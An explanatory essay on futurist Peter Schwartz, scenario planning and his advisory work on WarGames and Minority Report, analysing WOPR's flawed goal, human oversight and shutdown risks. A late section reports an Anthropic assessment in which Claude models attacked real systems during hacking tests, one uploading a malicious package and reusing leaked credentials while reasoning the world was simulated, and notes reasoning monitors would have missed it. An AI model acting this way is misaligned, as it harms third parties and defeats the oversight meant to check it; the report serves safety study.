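# Peter Schwartz's work on WarGames and Minority Report, and how the films portray the risks of technology

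## Who is Peter Schwartz, and why do filmmakers consult a futurist?

Peter Schwartz (born 1946) is an American futurist who advised the makers of two well-known films about technology going wrong. He works in scenario planning, which involves describing several plausible futures and testing present decisions against each, rather than relying on one forecast. In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager with a home computer dials into WOPR (War Operation Plan Response), a military machine that simulates nuclear war and controls the missiles, and he nearly starts a real war. In *Minority Report* (2002), a police programme called Precrime arrests people for murders they have not yet committed. Accounts of what Schwartz did for the two films differ, and many come from Schwartz himself.

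### From SRI to Salesforce

Born in a refugee camp, Schwartz reached the United States in 1951 and trained as an aeronautical engineer. In 1972 he joined the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation in California. He worked there mainly for government departments, according to *Interview with Peter Schwartz* (Williams, 2003), and became director of its Strategic Environment Center, which studied business conditions, lifestyles and consumer values. In *The futurist equation*, a Big Think video talk from about 2022, Schwartz says he was one of the first thousand people online. This experience is relevant to *WarGames* because its writers did most of their research around 1979, when few people outside organisations like SRI had used a networked computer. One of the writers recalls in MEL Magazine that they met "a futurist group" during their research visits.

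Schwartz left SRI at the end of 1981 for the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell in London, where he headed scenario planning from 1982 to 1986. In 1988 he and several friends founded Global Business Network (GBN), a scenario-planning consultancy, which he chaired until 2011, according to The Long Now Foundation's *Peter Schwartz*. Since then he has run strategic planning at Salesforce, a business-software company.

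GBN sold its clients access to interesting people as much as advice. The Irish Times' *What is GBN?* put the network at more than 100 professionals, including the novelists William Gibson and Bruce Sterling, the musician Brian Eno and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. For an early project with the telephone company AT&T, Schwartz brought in the rock singer Peter Gabriel. An executive warned Gabriel that digital discs would allow perfect pirated copies, and Gabriel replied that he would treat the copies as free advertising and make his money from concerts. Schwartz tells the story to show why planners need outsiders. It also suggests why he was useful to Steven Spielberg, who wanted experts to imagine the world of *Minority Report* at a closed meeting in 1999. By then, Schwartz had spent a decade bringing such people together.

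### How scenario planning works

*Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the French government, the US military and the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to that military, in the 1950s. Shell brought it into business in the 1970s. Schwartz did much to popularise it, especially with his book *The Art of the Long View* (1991). *Plotting Your Scenarios* (Schwartz and Ogilvy, 1998) defines scenarios as "narratives of alternative environments in which today's decisions may be played out" and states that they are not predictions.

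In the Big Think talk, Schwartz describes how IBM decided in 1981 to make a personal computer. The company forecast that sales would peak at about 200,000 and drop almost to nothing within a couple of years, so it bought its chips from Intel and its operating system from Bill Gates and put them in a box. The real figure, he says, was 25 million. (His numbers are loose, and a few sentences later he gives the forecast as 240,000.) The made-up exercise below uses IBM's real decision to illustrate the procedure. It follows the steps in *The Schwartz/Global Business Network Approach* by FoAM, a network of artists and researchers.

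The planners start with the decision, which is whether IBM should buy the chips and operating system or make its own. They list whatever might affect the outcome, such as the price of chips, Apple's next move, or whether offices will trust small computers. They rank these factors by importance and uncertainty, and keep the two that rank highest on both. Suppose these are how many people will want a personal computer, and whether buyers will insist on an IBM or accept any machine that runs the same programs. The planners take the two ends of each factor's range and combine them to get four possible futures.

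| | Buyers insist on an IBM | Buyers accept any machine that runs the same programs |
|---|---|---|
| Demand stays small | Buying in saves money on a minor product | Rivals appear, but there is little to fight over |
| Demand becomes huge | IBM sells millions of machines and pays its suppliers well | Rivals buy the same parts, undercut IBM, and the suppliers keep the profit |

Then they write each box up as a story, detailed enough that a manager can imagine working in it, and ask how the decision would turn out. Buying the operating system from another company looks sensible in three of the boxes. In the fourth, where demand becomes huge and buyers will take any compatible machine, it is a disaster, and that is roughly what happened. IBM could have acted on this without deciding which future was coming. It might still have bought the system but paid extra for exclusive rights, or kept a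 small team working on one of its own.

A forecaster would have put the same effort into a better estimate of demand. That estimate would be useful, but the whole decision would then depend on one number. A scenario planner asks which decision would still work if that number were badly wrong. Schwartz said in Axios' *How to predict the future(s)* (2021) that the work is about "making decisions in the face of uncertainty".

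Probability still matters, though, because how much IBM should pay for exclusive rights surely depends on how likely the bad future is, and the four stories don't estimate that. Chermack and colleagues describe a proposal by the researchers Smit and Moraitis to combine scenarios with game theory and option valuation, because scenarios alone often lack the numbers needed for a concrete bid. FoAM, which uses the method in its own workshops, also warns that using two axes pushes people towards opposites and can lose the variety in between.

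Schwartz does not always follow his own rule about prediction. "Very rarely have we really missed," he boasted at 58 in TIME's profile *Forecasting*. If the scenarios cover both ends of each big uncertainty, it would be quite hard to miss, so the record he claims doesn't show a client whether the scenarios improved anyone's decisions. His record as a plain forecaster is mixed. In 1997 he and Peter Leyden wrote "The Long Boom", a magazine cover story that promised 25 years of prosperity and freedom. Open Culture's *How to Predict What the World Will Look Like in 2122* notes that readers have since ridiculed the promise, but that the article's list of things that might spoil it, including a new cold war with China and an "uncontrollable plague", has held up rather well.

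### The forty-one scenarios

In October 2003, while in London to promote a book, Schwartz told Williams about an early failure. The White House had asked him to outline possible futures, and nobody in the room believed any of the 41 scenarios he presented. He said 27 of them had since come true. He concluded that the most accurate plan in the world was useless "if you could not change minds", and resolved to make people see.

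Both the account and the score are Schwartz's own. Two publications from 1977 may support the account. In February the National Science Foundation, a US government research funder, published Schwartz (1977), *Assessment of future national and international problem areas*, from a project he led at SRI's Center for the Study of Social Policy. In October the magazine The Futurist printed a list from the same centre, *Forty-one Future Problem* (1977). The number and the centre match his account, but the client was the Foundation, the entries are problems rather than scenarios, and the link to a White House briefing is still a guess.

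If the guess is right, the list helps explain both the score and the disbelief. Item 29, which predates *WarGames* by six years, describes a growing dependence on computers, with lives at risk from accidental or deliberate disruption. Item 35 describes cheap microcomputers allowing so many files on private individuals that nobody can know who is keeping them. Both look like correct predictions. Other entries, such as teenage alcoholism or the loss of political and social cohesion, describe trends that the researchers thought were already under way, and it is hard to say what would prove them wrong. Item 20 suggests that psychics, on whom Precrime also relies in *Minority Report*, might obtain confidential information. A sceptical official could have found plenty to doubt in the list.

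Other evidence supports the lesson Schwartz drew. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study by González and Heracleous of NASA's Johnson Space Center, where in 2005 planners picked a team from outside the leadership to write twenty-year scenarios. One of the futures the team proposed was that the centre might link NASA with commercial and foreign partners. At a retreat in 2006 the centre's leaders rejected the scenarios, many of them because they thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic, and wrote their own, in which NASA stayed dominant. Yet the idea later gained support, and the centre formed alliances with industry. People can therefore reject a scenario when it is presented and still absorb it, which makes Schwartz's conclusion look a little too bleak.

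The White House story probably helps explain why Schwartz would agree to help a filmmaker more than why one would ask. By his own account, Spielberg approached him. The story fits well enough with an interest in film, since Schwartz and Ogilvy want planners to write scenarios as "absorbing, convincing stories", and a film is such a story with a far larger audience. But the consequence Williams reports is that Schwartz tired of civilian departments that ignored his reports and moved into business, where he thought people would act on good ideas. Schwartz also told the story a year after *Minority Report* came out, when the moral about engaging an audience would have come easily to mind.

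### Four credits and two kinds of adviser

Schwartz's usual list of films has four entries: *WarGames*, *Sneakers* (1992, about hackers and a code-breaking device), *Deep Impact* (1998, about a comet on course for Earth) and *Minority Report*. Most of the evidence for the list comes from biographical notes. CNAS's *Peter Schwartz*, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, lists all four and describes Schwartz as a "script consultant", as do the notes from Edge, a website of essays by scientists, and Salesforce, his employer. All three also call the last film "The Minority Report", the title of the Philip K. Dick story it is based on. They look like copies of one text and should probably count as one source. The Long Now Foundation, on whose board Schwartz sat, names only *WarGames* and *Sneakers*. There is more evidence for *Minority Report*, since Williams saw him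 on the panel at the London press launch and Schwartz has described Spielberg's request. There is little evidence for *Sneakers* and *Deep Impact* beyond the notes.

The term "script consultant" can cover very different jobs. David Kirby, a geneticist who became a scholar of science communication, has interviewed many of these consultants. In *The Future Is Now*, Kirby (2010) names the engineer John Underkoffler as the primary science consultant on *Minority Report*. Underkoffler worked with Spielberg, the actors and the effects technicians before and during filming. He compiled a dictionary of the hand gestures that control the hero's computer, and made training videos to keep the gestures consistent from shot to shot. A production adviser of this kind answers day-to-day questions, such as whether the machine would respond to a particular movement or what would happen if the actor shook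 someone's hand.

A futurist mostly comes in earlier, while the writer or director is still deciding what the story is about or what sort of world it happens in. The questions are broader, such as whether the events could happen at all, and what else would or wouldn't have changed by then. Schwartz told Williams, for example, that because cities evolve, the centre in *Minority Report* has futuristic buildings while old terraces still stand farther out.

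Journalists tend to treat the two jobs as one. The TIME profile describes the film's talking advertisements, animated cereal box and self-updating newspaper as "All from Schwartz", whereas Kirby says Underkoffler helped design all of the film's technologies. One person may have proposed an idea and another developed it, but "all" is hard to believe when Schwartz himself describes his task as bringing together a team.

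Kirby said in a 2025 interview on the podcast From the Crows' Nest that experts make a film's story plausible and give the publicity department something to use. Schwartz's seat on that London panel presumably served both purposes. Kirby added that experts also help by supplying constraints, because a writer who can make up anything has trouble starting, and a few facts give the imagination something to work with.

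### Kirby's two concepts

Kirby has also named two ways a film can affect what people do about a technology. One is the *diegetic prototype*, a technology that a film shows working, so that audiences and funders come to think it feasible and wanted. "Diegesis" is the film scholar's word for the fictional world, in which the device works and people use it without remark. Kirby's opening case is *Threshold* (1981), a drama about an artificial heart. Robert Jarvik designed the heart in the film after his own Jarvik-7, and the film shows that donor hearts are scarce, that the patient remains the same person, and that the machine works. About a year later, surgeons in Utah put a Jarvik-7 into a living man. The film can't have caused the invention, since Jarvik had already built the heart and tested it in animals, but it could make the public less afraid of it. In *Too Much Truth* (Byrne, 2019),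 Kirby calls such devices "pre-product placements", advertisements for things that nobody can buy until somebody pays to develop them.

Kirby uses the term *WarGames effect* for a film that frightens people into acting on a danger by showing that it can be prevented. He compares such films to the Ghost of Christmas Future, who shows Scrooge a fate he can still escape. Scientists join these productions because they want attention or money for a neglected problem. One who worked on an asteroid film told Kirby about the "giggle effect", meaning that people laughed when anyone raised the risk of an impact. After *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, Kirby says, politicians asked what was being done and funding rose. He acknowledges that a film has to catch on first. Seismologists advised *San Andreas* (2015), but he thinks it changed nothing because nobody kept talking about it.

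Like the ghost who shows Scrooge his future, a scenario planner describes a future in the hope that someone will decide differently today. But the planner offers four futures to compare, while a film has room for only one and tries to make it convincing. Kirby told Byrne that using narrative to push the public towards a single position is "just manipulation". Schwartz's wish to make people see comes close to manipulation in this sense. He insisted to Williams that he wanted better responses from his audience, not the right ones, though Williams struggled to get him to say what made a response better.

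## What did Schwartz contribute to WarGames, and how does its computer go wrong?

*WarGames* began in 1979 as a story with no computers in it. Lawrence Lasker had watched a television documentary about the physicist Stephen Hawking, and wondered what would happen if Hawking found a unified theory of physics but his illness kept him from telling anyone. Such a man would need a successor, and Lasker imagined a juvenile delinquent too clever for his surroundings. His friend Walter Parkes, a documentary maker, had separately come across a book about a middle-class family with a child prodigy. They started a screenplay called *The Genius*. In StarTalk's *How Storytelling Prevented Nuclear War*, a 2023 interview with both men, Parkes says the nuclear war and the computers came out of their research.

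### What Schwartz told the writers

Accounts of the film usually credit Schwartz with connecting bright young hackers, computer games and the military, and Lasker largely confirms this. He told StarTalk that he called SRI the week after the writers got their deal, and the press officer arranged about five meetings. At the last one, with a group of futurists, Schwartz asked the writers whether they knew what the video-game company Atari was doing, and said the military was trying to piggyback on it. He thought that was where the writers' kid and dying scientist would meet.

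Lasker had left Schwartz out when he told the story a few years earlier, in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*. He mentions the "futurist group" only in passing and doesn't credit it with any particular idea. He says the plot came together when Keith Critchlow, who had worked with Parkes on a documentary about American Nazis, told them that computers could communicate over phone lines, which gave the boy a way to reach the scientist's world from his bedroom.

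These versions are compatible. In both, the writers meet the futurists first and later learn about phone lines, which are a revelation to them. It is unclear how much Schwartz's remark mattered. The article about Reagan and cybersecurity may omit it because Lasker thought it minor, or because an editor cut it. The 2023 version comes 44 years after the event. Other accounts had been naming Schwartz for years by then and may have influenced Lasker's memory.

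In *Is this a game, or is it real?*, an essay on the film and the history of computer games, Mandel quotes Schwartz from a panel that Google held in 2008 for the film's 25th anniversary. Schwartz described a culture of kids who were inventing a new world, and said "the thing that binds them together are games". He thought that culture was what the film captured best. He doesn't claim in this passage to have brought it to the film, though kids, computers and games are most of the combination that Lasker says Schwartz proposed. Mandel calls Schwartz a technology consultant but doesn't describe him reading a draft.

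### Ware, Lewis and the way in

Lasker lived close to RAND and spent so much time in its library that he got to know Willis Ware, a computer scientist there. According to Lasker, Ware had designed the computer system at NORAD, the North American command that watches for missile attacks. The writers' plot needed a teenager to get into a top-secret military computer, but officially such computers had no outside connection. Ware told them this was nonsense, because people who wanted to work from home at the weekend would leave themselves a way in.

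David Scott Lewis, a young hacker from the UCLA computer club, supplied the methods. He used to have his computer dial phone numbers in turn until another computer answered, which is how the film's hero finds WOPR. Lasker would call him while writing a scene, and once asked how to make a computer play against itself. Lewis told him to set the number of players to zero, and the film's climax depends on that answer.

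Lewis claims more than this. He told Fisher, in *Q&A*, that the project had nothing to do with hacking until the writers met him, in 1978 or 1979, and that it then "went into a different direction". But in MEL Magazine he puts the meeting around the time of Reagan's "Star Wars" plan for missile defence, which Reagan announced in March 1983, less than three months before the film opened. Lewis's memory for dates is therefore poor, and his claim depends on who spoke to the writers first. He is more convincing about the hero's habits, since Lasker agrees that some of what the character does comes from Lewis.

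One of Lasker's memories helps to date the change. He told StarTalk that he and Parkes were working in his Santa Monica flat and wondering whether anyone would believe their plot. They turned on the evening news and heard that the United States had gone on nuclear alert for three minutes because someone had left a simulation tape in a computer. This was almost certainly NORAD's false alarm of November 1979. If so, by then the writers already had a plot in which a simulation is mistaken for an attack, and the meeting at SRI, at the start of their research, took place even earlier.

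Schwartz can reasonably be credited with the setting, in which the military's interest in video games brings the boy and the scientist together. That idea matters a great deal to the story, even if he contributed it in a single remark. Critchlow, Ware and Lewis explained how the boy could get into the computer. No account connects Schwartz with WOPR's faults, the ending, or the film's argument about human control.

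### A general's support and a lighter film

That argument was already in the script when the writers toured NORAD's headquarters in Colorado. General James Hartinger, the commander, said he understood they were writing a film about him and invited them for a drink. In MEL Magazine, Lasker recalls that Hartinger loved the message that nuclear weapons need a human in the loop, meaning that a machine cannot take a consequential action until a person approves it. According to Lasker, Hartinger said the Department of Defense kept pressing him to take people out to make everything faster, but there had been false alarms, and he slept well knowing that he was in charge. Hartinger had an obvious interest in staying in command, and only Lasker reports the conversation. Hartinger became the model for the film's General Beringer, who also distrusts the machine.

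The film's tone became lighter after John Badham replaced Martin Brest as director three weeks into production. Badham thought Brest had shot the young leads too darkly, and he wanted them to look as if they were having fun. Lewis told Fisher that the original screenplay also had a darker hero and much more detail about hacking, which the director thought audiences of the time would not follow. In the finished film, the hero, David Lightman, is a likeable boy playing about, so viewers forgive him for breaking into a military computer and look for the fault in the computer and the adults who trusted it.

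### How WOPR nearly starts a war

Two officers in an underground missile post receive an order to launch. The senior officer wants to speak to someone by phone before he kills millions of people. He takes his hand off his key and says he is sorry, while the junior officer points a gun at him. The order was a drill, and crews elsewhere have also failed it. John McKittrick, NORAD's computer specialist, concludes that the military must take people "out of the loop". It replaces the officers with an electronic link that lets WOPR send launch orders straight to the missiles.

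In Seattle, David is dialling numbers in search of a games company when an unknown machine answers. He gets in by guessing the password, "Joshua", the name of designer Stephen Falken's dead son. The machine suggests chess, but David insists on Global Thermonuclear War, takes the Soviet side and picks American cities as targets.

NORAD's screens show incoming Soviet missiles. David breaks the connection and the alarm passes, but WOPR mistakes him for Falken and continues the game to win it. It fills the screens with invented bombers and submarines, and the commanders raise the alert level. When David asks whether this is a game or real, WOPR replies, "What's the difference?" He escapes from custody, finds Falken and brings him to NORAD, where the screens now show a full-scale attack. Falken persuades Beringer to wait until the first bases should have been hit, and the bases report that they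 are unharmed. WOPR then begins guessing the launch codes to fire the missiles itself.

One reader of *War Games* (2023), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, liked that the machine is "neither evil nor committed to some grand cause" and doesn't understand what its actions mean. The near-disaster must therefore have come from how people built and used the machine, and they made several separate mistakes.

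The first problem is the computer's goal. McKittrick's colleague Paul Richter explains to visitors that WOPR fights the Third World War over and over, "counts the dead, and it looks for ways to improve the score". That is acceptable in a planning tool, because its wars are imaginary. But the score gives no credit for avoiding a war, and nobody changes it when McKittrick connects the tool to real missiles. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *WarGames* instead attributes the failure to designers who didn't equip the machine to tell practice from reality. That is true of the designers, but it may not be the deeper problem, because a machine that could tell the war was real, and still aimed only to win, might launch anyway.

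WOPR takes the launch decision away from the officers at the keys, but the president and the generals keep theirs. The writers describe the premise as getting rid of the humans, which is true of the officers. Another reader of Computational Complexity objects that the military built WOPR to launch "on human authority", which is why it has to trick the commanders or find the codes. That objection is also right, because it concerns the president and the generals.

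The officers who refused to turn their keys were an unrecognized safeguard. They were right to refuse, since no attack was under way, but McKittrick's drill counted them as failures because it measured only obedience. Mandel notices that the senior officer has just dealt with a faulty alarm light by having his colleague tap it, so the officer knows that equipment goes wrong. McKittrick does have a point, because a threat to retaliate deters nobody if the enemy expects many of the crews to refuse. But his remedy removes the people who could stop a launch ordered by mistake.

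Garrett Gross, a security executive who has seen the film more than twenty times, partly sides with McKittrick. He told IT Brew that when an intruder is already moving through a network and the response needs someone to click "approve", "you've already lost". He would have people write the rules beforehand and let machines enforce them at machine speed. For WOPR, one rule would be that it may never look for launch codes. This would prevent the last stage of the crisis, but it wouldn't help with the stage before, when the generals, acting with full authority, nearly order a launch themselves against an attack that doesn't exist.

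The commanders come that close because they trust the display. WOPR plays the war and also supplies the picture on the screens, so they have no separate view of what is happening. Falken tells Beringer that he is looking at "a computer-enhanced hallucination" and begs him not to act like a machine. A call to the bases settles the question because it provides information that doesn't come through WOPR. A human in the loop gives little protection if everything he knows comes from the machine he is supposed to check.

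WOPR is also too dangerous to switch off. When a general demands that someone unplug it, he learns that the computers in the silos would treat a shutdown as a sign that NORAD had been destroyed, and would launch. WOPR never has to resist being switched off, because its owners have already created this danger. Computational Complexity suggests unplugging the computers in the silos as well. A reader replies, as the film does, that there are over a thousand missiles and no time, but then offers a better solution. The system accepts a launch code only at DEFCON 1, the highest level of alert, so the generals could have lowered the level. That looks like a hole in the plot, but the shutdown problem itself is well thought out. A country might want its missiles to fire if headquarters goes silent, so that an enemy could not escape retaliation by striking headquarters first.

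### Reassuring or evasive?

With the countdown running, David and Falken get WOPR to play tic-tac-toe against itself, and every game is a draw. WOPR then runs through all its plans for nuclear war, finds no winner in any of them, and announces that "the only winning move is not to play". It gives up control of the missiles and suggests a game of chess.

An earlier scene sets this up. In dialogue reproduced in Movie Mistakes' *Quotes from John Wood movies and TV shows*, Falken says the one lesson he could never teach Joshua was futility, or knowing when to give up. David's friend Jennifer no longer plays tic-tac-toe because it always ends in a tie. Falken argues that nuclear war is just as pointless, although the people in the war room think they can win one with "acceptable losses".

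This is partly reassuring, because the ability to learn that made WOPR dangerous also lets it correct itself once somebody gives it the right experience. The story is an excellent message about nuclear war, but it leaves out the difficult step in correcting a machine.

Suppose WOPR scores one point for a win and nothing for any other result. Tic-tac-toe between good players then scores zero, as does every nuclear war it simulates. Refusing to play also scores zero, so WOPR has no reason to choose peace. It would choose peace only if its score also counted deaths as a loss, so that a war with 200 million dead scored far below zero. But then it would have learned all it needed from its first simulated war, without playing tic-tac-toe. The script adds this penalty for deaths just when the plot requires it.

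A defender of the film could reply that Falken was trying to teach WOPR a habit of abandoning pointless games. That habit would be enough as long as none of the wars had a winner, which depends on what counts as winning. Mandel links Falken's complaint about the war room to PD-59, a directive that President Carter signed in 1980. It aimed to ensure that, in a nuclear war, the enemy would fail to achieve his goals and lose more than he gained. By that standard, some of WOPR's wars might well have had a winner, in which case the same lesson would have led it to launch.

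The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says that Badham's films often "collapse into ethical confusion" when anyone looks closely at their liberal politics. That is harsh on such an enjoyable film, but the ending partly supports the criticism. Everyone celebrates when WOPR decides not to launch, but nobody mentions putting the officers back at their keys, so the computer is still in control of the missiles.

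### The opposite mistake in 2026

Ware's advice about supposedly isolated computers evidently still applies. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests of their hacking skills. In each test the model had to find a hidden piece of text on a target machine. The instructions described the test as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open.

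The Claude models were acting in the real world, but some of them treated it as a game. WOPR made the opposite error when it mistook a game for reality and was ready to launch real missiles in response to an imaginary attack.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most people install Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that none of this was real. A second, unreleased Anthropic model tested its surroundings at length and decided that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most reruns from points in the same record it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but wrongly assumed that the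 company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target.

In July, Anthropic had said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it had withdrawn that explanation and regretted relying on Claude's statements about its beliefs. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the record, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same computer outputs one at a time and without the task, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. More than once, when Mythos 5 came across evidence that its internet connection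 was live, it remarked that its plan would succeed either way, which is close to WOPR's "What's the difference?"

A problem like the one with the display also arose when Anthropic tested automatic monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Like NORAD's commanders, they depended on an account of events from the system they were meant to check.

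Claude has not had a sudden lesson like the one the computer in WarGames learns from tic-tac-toe. In a rebuilt version of one such test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. Anthropic thinks changes in training probably explain part of the improvement, but it is cautious about the numbers. When it recreated the Mythos 5 incident for the newer models, they did harm only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.

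## What did Schwartz and the 1999 expert meeting contribute to Minority Report?

Schwartz seems to have come to *Minority Report* through *WarGames*. Walter Parkes, who co-wrote *WarGames*, had become head of DreamWorks, and he put Steven Spielberg in touch with Schwartz and GBN. Alex McDowell, the production designer of *Minority Report*, recorded this in the MIT Center for Bits and Atoms' *Notes following the Science in Hollywood* (2003), seven months after the film opened. Schwartz says that Spielberg approached him, and both accounts can be true if Parkes made the introduction.

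### The 1999 expert meeting

The filmmakers had no script yet. They chose which parts of the future to discuss, and McDowell's department prepared a package of pictures in the style Spielberg seemed to favour. A dozen science experts then met privately with the filmmakers for two days in a Santa Monica hotel. According to McDowell, the experts supported some of the filmmakers' ideas and "effectively debunked others", and both the story and the look of the film changed direction. He gives no example of a change to the story, so it is hard to tell how much of the plot came from the meeting.

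MIT News' *MIT grad directs Spielberg in the science of moviemaking* instead reports that 15 people attended for three days. It names the novelist Douglas Coupland, the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, the urban planner Peter Calthorpe, and three people with MIT connections: Neil Gershenfeld of the Media Lab, the architecture dean William Mitchell, and Stewart Brand, who had co-founded GBN with Schwartz. Two days is somewhat more likely, because McDowell was at the meeting. The head count may depend on who was counted as an expert. Lanier (2002), in *A Minority within the Minority*, lists Joel Garreau as a member of the team, but Garreau was a journalist whom Spielberg had invited to cover the event.

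Lanier remembers that the film kept switching between the paranoia of Philip K. Dick's story and Spielberg's idealism. The early pictures looked like 1950s science fiction illustrations, which showed the kind of future Dick was reacting against. Lanier also remembers an afternoon when everyone in the room suddenly seemed to be imagining the same world. He may be overstating their agreement, since MIT News reports that the group never reached a consensus.

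McDowell and the film's prop master next spent a day at the MIT Media Lab, where researchers showed them projects including gesture recognition and a kitchen of the future. There they met John Underkoffler. McDowell hired him to work on gestures, but he ended up answering questions from nearly every department until the end of production. The designers also consulted Frank Gehry's architecture office, the architect Greg Lynn, and scientists from companies that had paid to have their brands in the film.

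McDowell collected the results in what the crew called the "2054 bible", which Underkoffler described in Salon's *Will the future really look like “Minority Report”?* (2002) as about 80 pages long. It explained why cities had grown upwards and let green land return around them, how politics had changed, and how rich and poor lived. It even described the weapons and small robots. The background could influence the plot because the designers started work at the same time as the writer, which McDowell says is unusual.

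Schwartz's main contribution was therefore to find the experts and help bring them together, as GBN did for its corporate clients. The filmmakers clearly valued this. The title "script consultant" in his biographical notes is rather odd, since the meeting was held before the script existed. Big Think's *Scenario Planning* page goes further and calls him "the futurist behind Minority Report".

### Who thought of what?

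TIME's profile credits Schwartz alone with several of the film's inventions, but others remember them differently. Salon interviewed Underkoffler together with Harald Belker, who designed the film's vehicles, and Lanier wrote about his own part. Green Left's *A minority report on Minority Report* quotes a press report that attributes the advertisements to the experts and McDowell.

| Item | Who gets the credit, and according to whom |
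|---|---|
| Talking advertisements | Schwartz, according to TIME; Spielberg and McDowell, according to Underkoffler in Salon; Lanier's demonstrations, according to Lanier; the experts and McDowell, according to the report in Green Left |
| Cereal box and newspaper | Schwartz, according to TIME |
| Gestures that control the computer | Underkoffler, according to his own account in Salon and MIT News |
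| Gloves for the gestures | Lanier's demonstrations, according to Lanier |
| Gouging out eyes to fool scanners | Lanier, according to Lanier |
| Transport system | Mostly Gershenfeld, according to Lanier |

The gestures are the easiest contribution to attribute. Spielberg didn't want a keyboard, mouse or voice control, because audiences had already seen them, and asked for something like conducting an orchestra. Underkoffler devised a sign language, drawing partly on his research at MIT on rooms with built-in displays that also take input from the people in them. During filming, Spielberg described what the hero was doing with the images, and Underkoffler turned that into gestures and taught them to Tom Cruise. Cruise performed them without seeing the images, which the effects team added later. Kirby also gives Underkoffler the main credit, and nobody gives it to Schwartz.

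It is harder to establish who came up with the idea for the advertisements. Underkoffler told Salon that it was part of Spielberg and McDowell's conception "from the very beginning", but he joined the film after the expert meeting and so didn't see the beginning. Lanier was at the meeting, but he is claiming the idea for himself. Jeff Boortz, whose firm Concrete Pictures later handled the advertisements, said the script called for ones that recognised both the viewer and the viewer's state of mind. These accounts can all be true, since Lanier could have shown the filmmakers a demonstration, they could have built the film's world around it, and Boortz's firm could have made the version on the screen.

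Schwartz claims less credit than TIME gives him. He told Salesforce that personalised advertising and gesture control were among the ideas "the team came up with", which is probably closer to what happened. TIME is the only source that credits him with the cereal box and the newspaper, and it would be unwise to rely on it because the same sentence also credits him with the advertisements.

One reason for the confusion is that the experts got no screen credit. This annoyed Lanier, since the caterers got one and the publicity made much of the futurists. With no official list of who advised on what, we have to rely on interviews and articles for each expert's part. In *Science in Hollywood*, Gershenfeld drew up a programme for a meeting of scientists and filmmakers, with Underkoffler presenting the case of *Minority Report*. That programme may be a better guide to the daily work on the film.

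### Advice that Spielberg turned down

McDowell says Spielberg gave his designers great freedom but would not compromise on certain points, "regardless of (for example) science and logic". One was the gloves Cruise wears at the gesture screen. The designers objected to them on scientific grounds, and Lanier notes that they were already out of date in 2002. Another was the phones. The designers had learned from researchers that phones would soon fit into jewellery or clothing, and they thought the film's phones looked too much like those of the day.

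Spielberg wanted objects that the audience would recognise without explanation and that an actor could hold. This was reasonable, because a character talking to his cufflink in 2054 would need a line of dialogue to explain what he was doing. Real phones have also grown since the 1999 meeting, so the experts' advice doesn't look much better as a forecast.

The scientists also considered the police jetpacks unrealistic, but Spielberg included them as a tribute to old film serials. When Salon asked Belker what in the film was least likely to happen, he chose the "hover packs".

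Belker found the future the experts described at the meeting too strange for an audience to believe. He concluded that a designer has to tone down such a future to make it seem realistic. The film's designers dropped whatever viewers would find hard to accept, even if the experts thought it probable, whereas a scenario planner wants the client to consider a future that seems unlikely.

### How Precrime works

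Precrime depends on three people, whom the film calls precogs. Agatha and the twins Arthur and Dashiell lie drugged in a pool and have visions of murders before they happen. MIT News describes them as "computer-assisted". Machines record their visions and show them on a screen, but no computer predicts who will kill.

When the precogs foresee a murder, a machine engraves the names of the victim and the killer on wooden balls. The visions give the time but not the address. John Anderton, the police chief Cruise plays, searches the images for clues to the place while two outside witnesses watch by video link and approve the case. Officers then fly to the scene and arrest the person, sometimes seconds before the killing. The prisoner gets no trial and is put into an artificial sleep. Washington has had no murders for six years, and the country is about to vote on adopting the system nationwide.

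Danny Witwer, a Justice Department official, objects that these prisoners have broken no law. Anderton rolls a ball along a console, and Witwer catches it as it drops off the end. Anderton argues that the ball was certain to fall even though Witwer prevented it, and the comparison works because a ball can't choose whether to fall.

The precogs then name Anderton as the killer of a man he has never met. Iris Hineman, who helped create Precrime, tells him that the three sometimes disagree, and that the system destroys the dissenting vision, the "minority report" of the title, so that nobody will doubt the others. Anderton looks for his own minority report, but as the reviewer in Locus points out, there isn't one, because all three precogs agreed about him. He finds the man, points a gun at him exactly as in the vision, and decides not to murder him. The man, whom someone has paid to be a victim,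 then forces the gun to go off. The reviewer thinks the flaw in Precrime is simply that people can choose.

That flaw would be very hard to find in the programme's records. Suppose Precrime arrests 100 people, of whom 90 would have killed and 10 would have stopped themselves. The records would contain 100 arrests and no murders. They would be the same if 50 would have stopped themselves, so nobody can tell from six years without a murder how many prisoners are innocent. The dissenting visions might have helped someone estimate the number, but Precrime destroys them. Anderton's case is a rare test of a prediction because he learns what it is and nobody stops him from reaching the victim.

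A murderer in the film also exploits the way people clean up the data. Precogs sometimes see the same murder again, and the technicians delete these repeats, which they call echoes. Lamar Burgess, the director of Precrime, wants to kill Agatha's mother, who is trying to get her daughter back. He pays a man to try to drown her, and Precrime arrests the man. Burgess then drowns her himself in the same place and manner, so the technicians mistake the new vision for an echo and delete it.

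People are involved at every stage of Precrime. They make the predictions, interpret them, approve the cases and carry out the arrests. But like NORAD's commanders in *WarGames*, the outside witnesses see only what the system shows them, which never includes a minority report.

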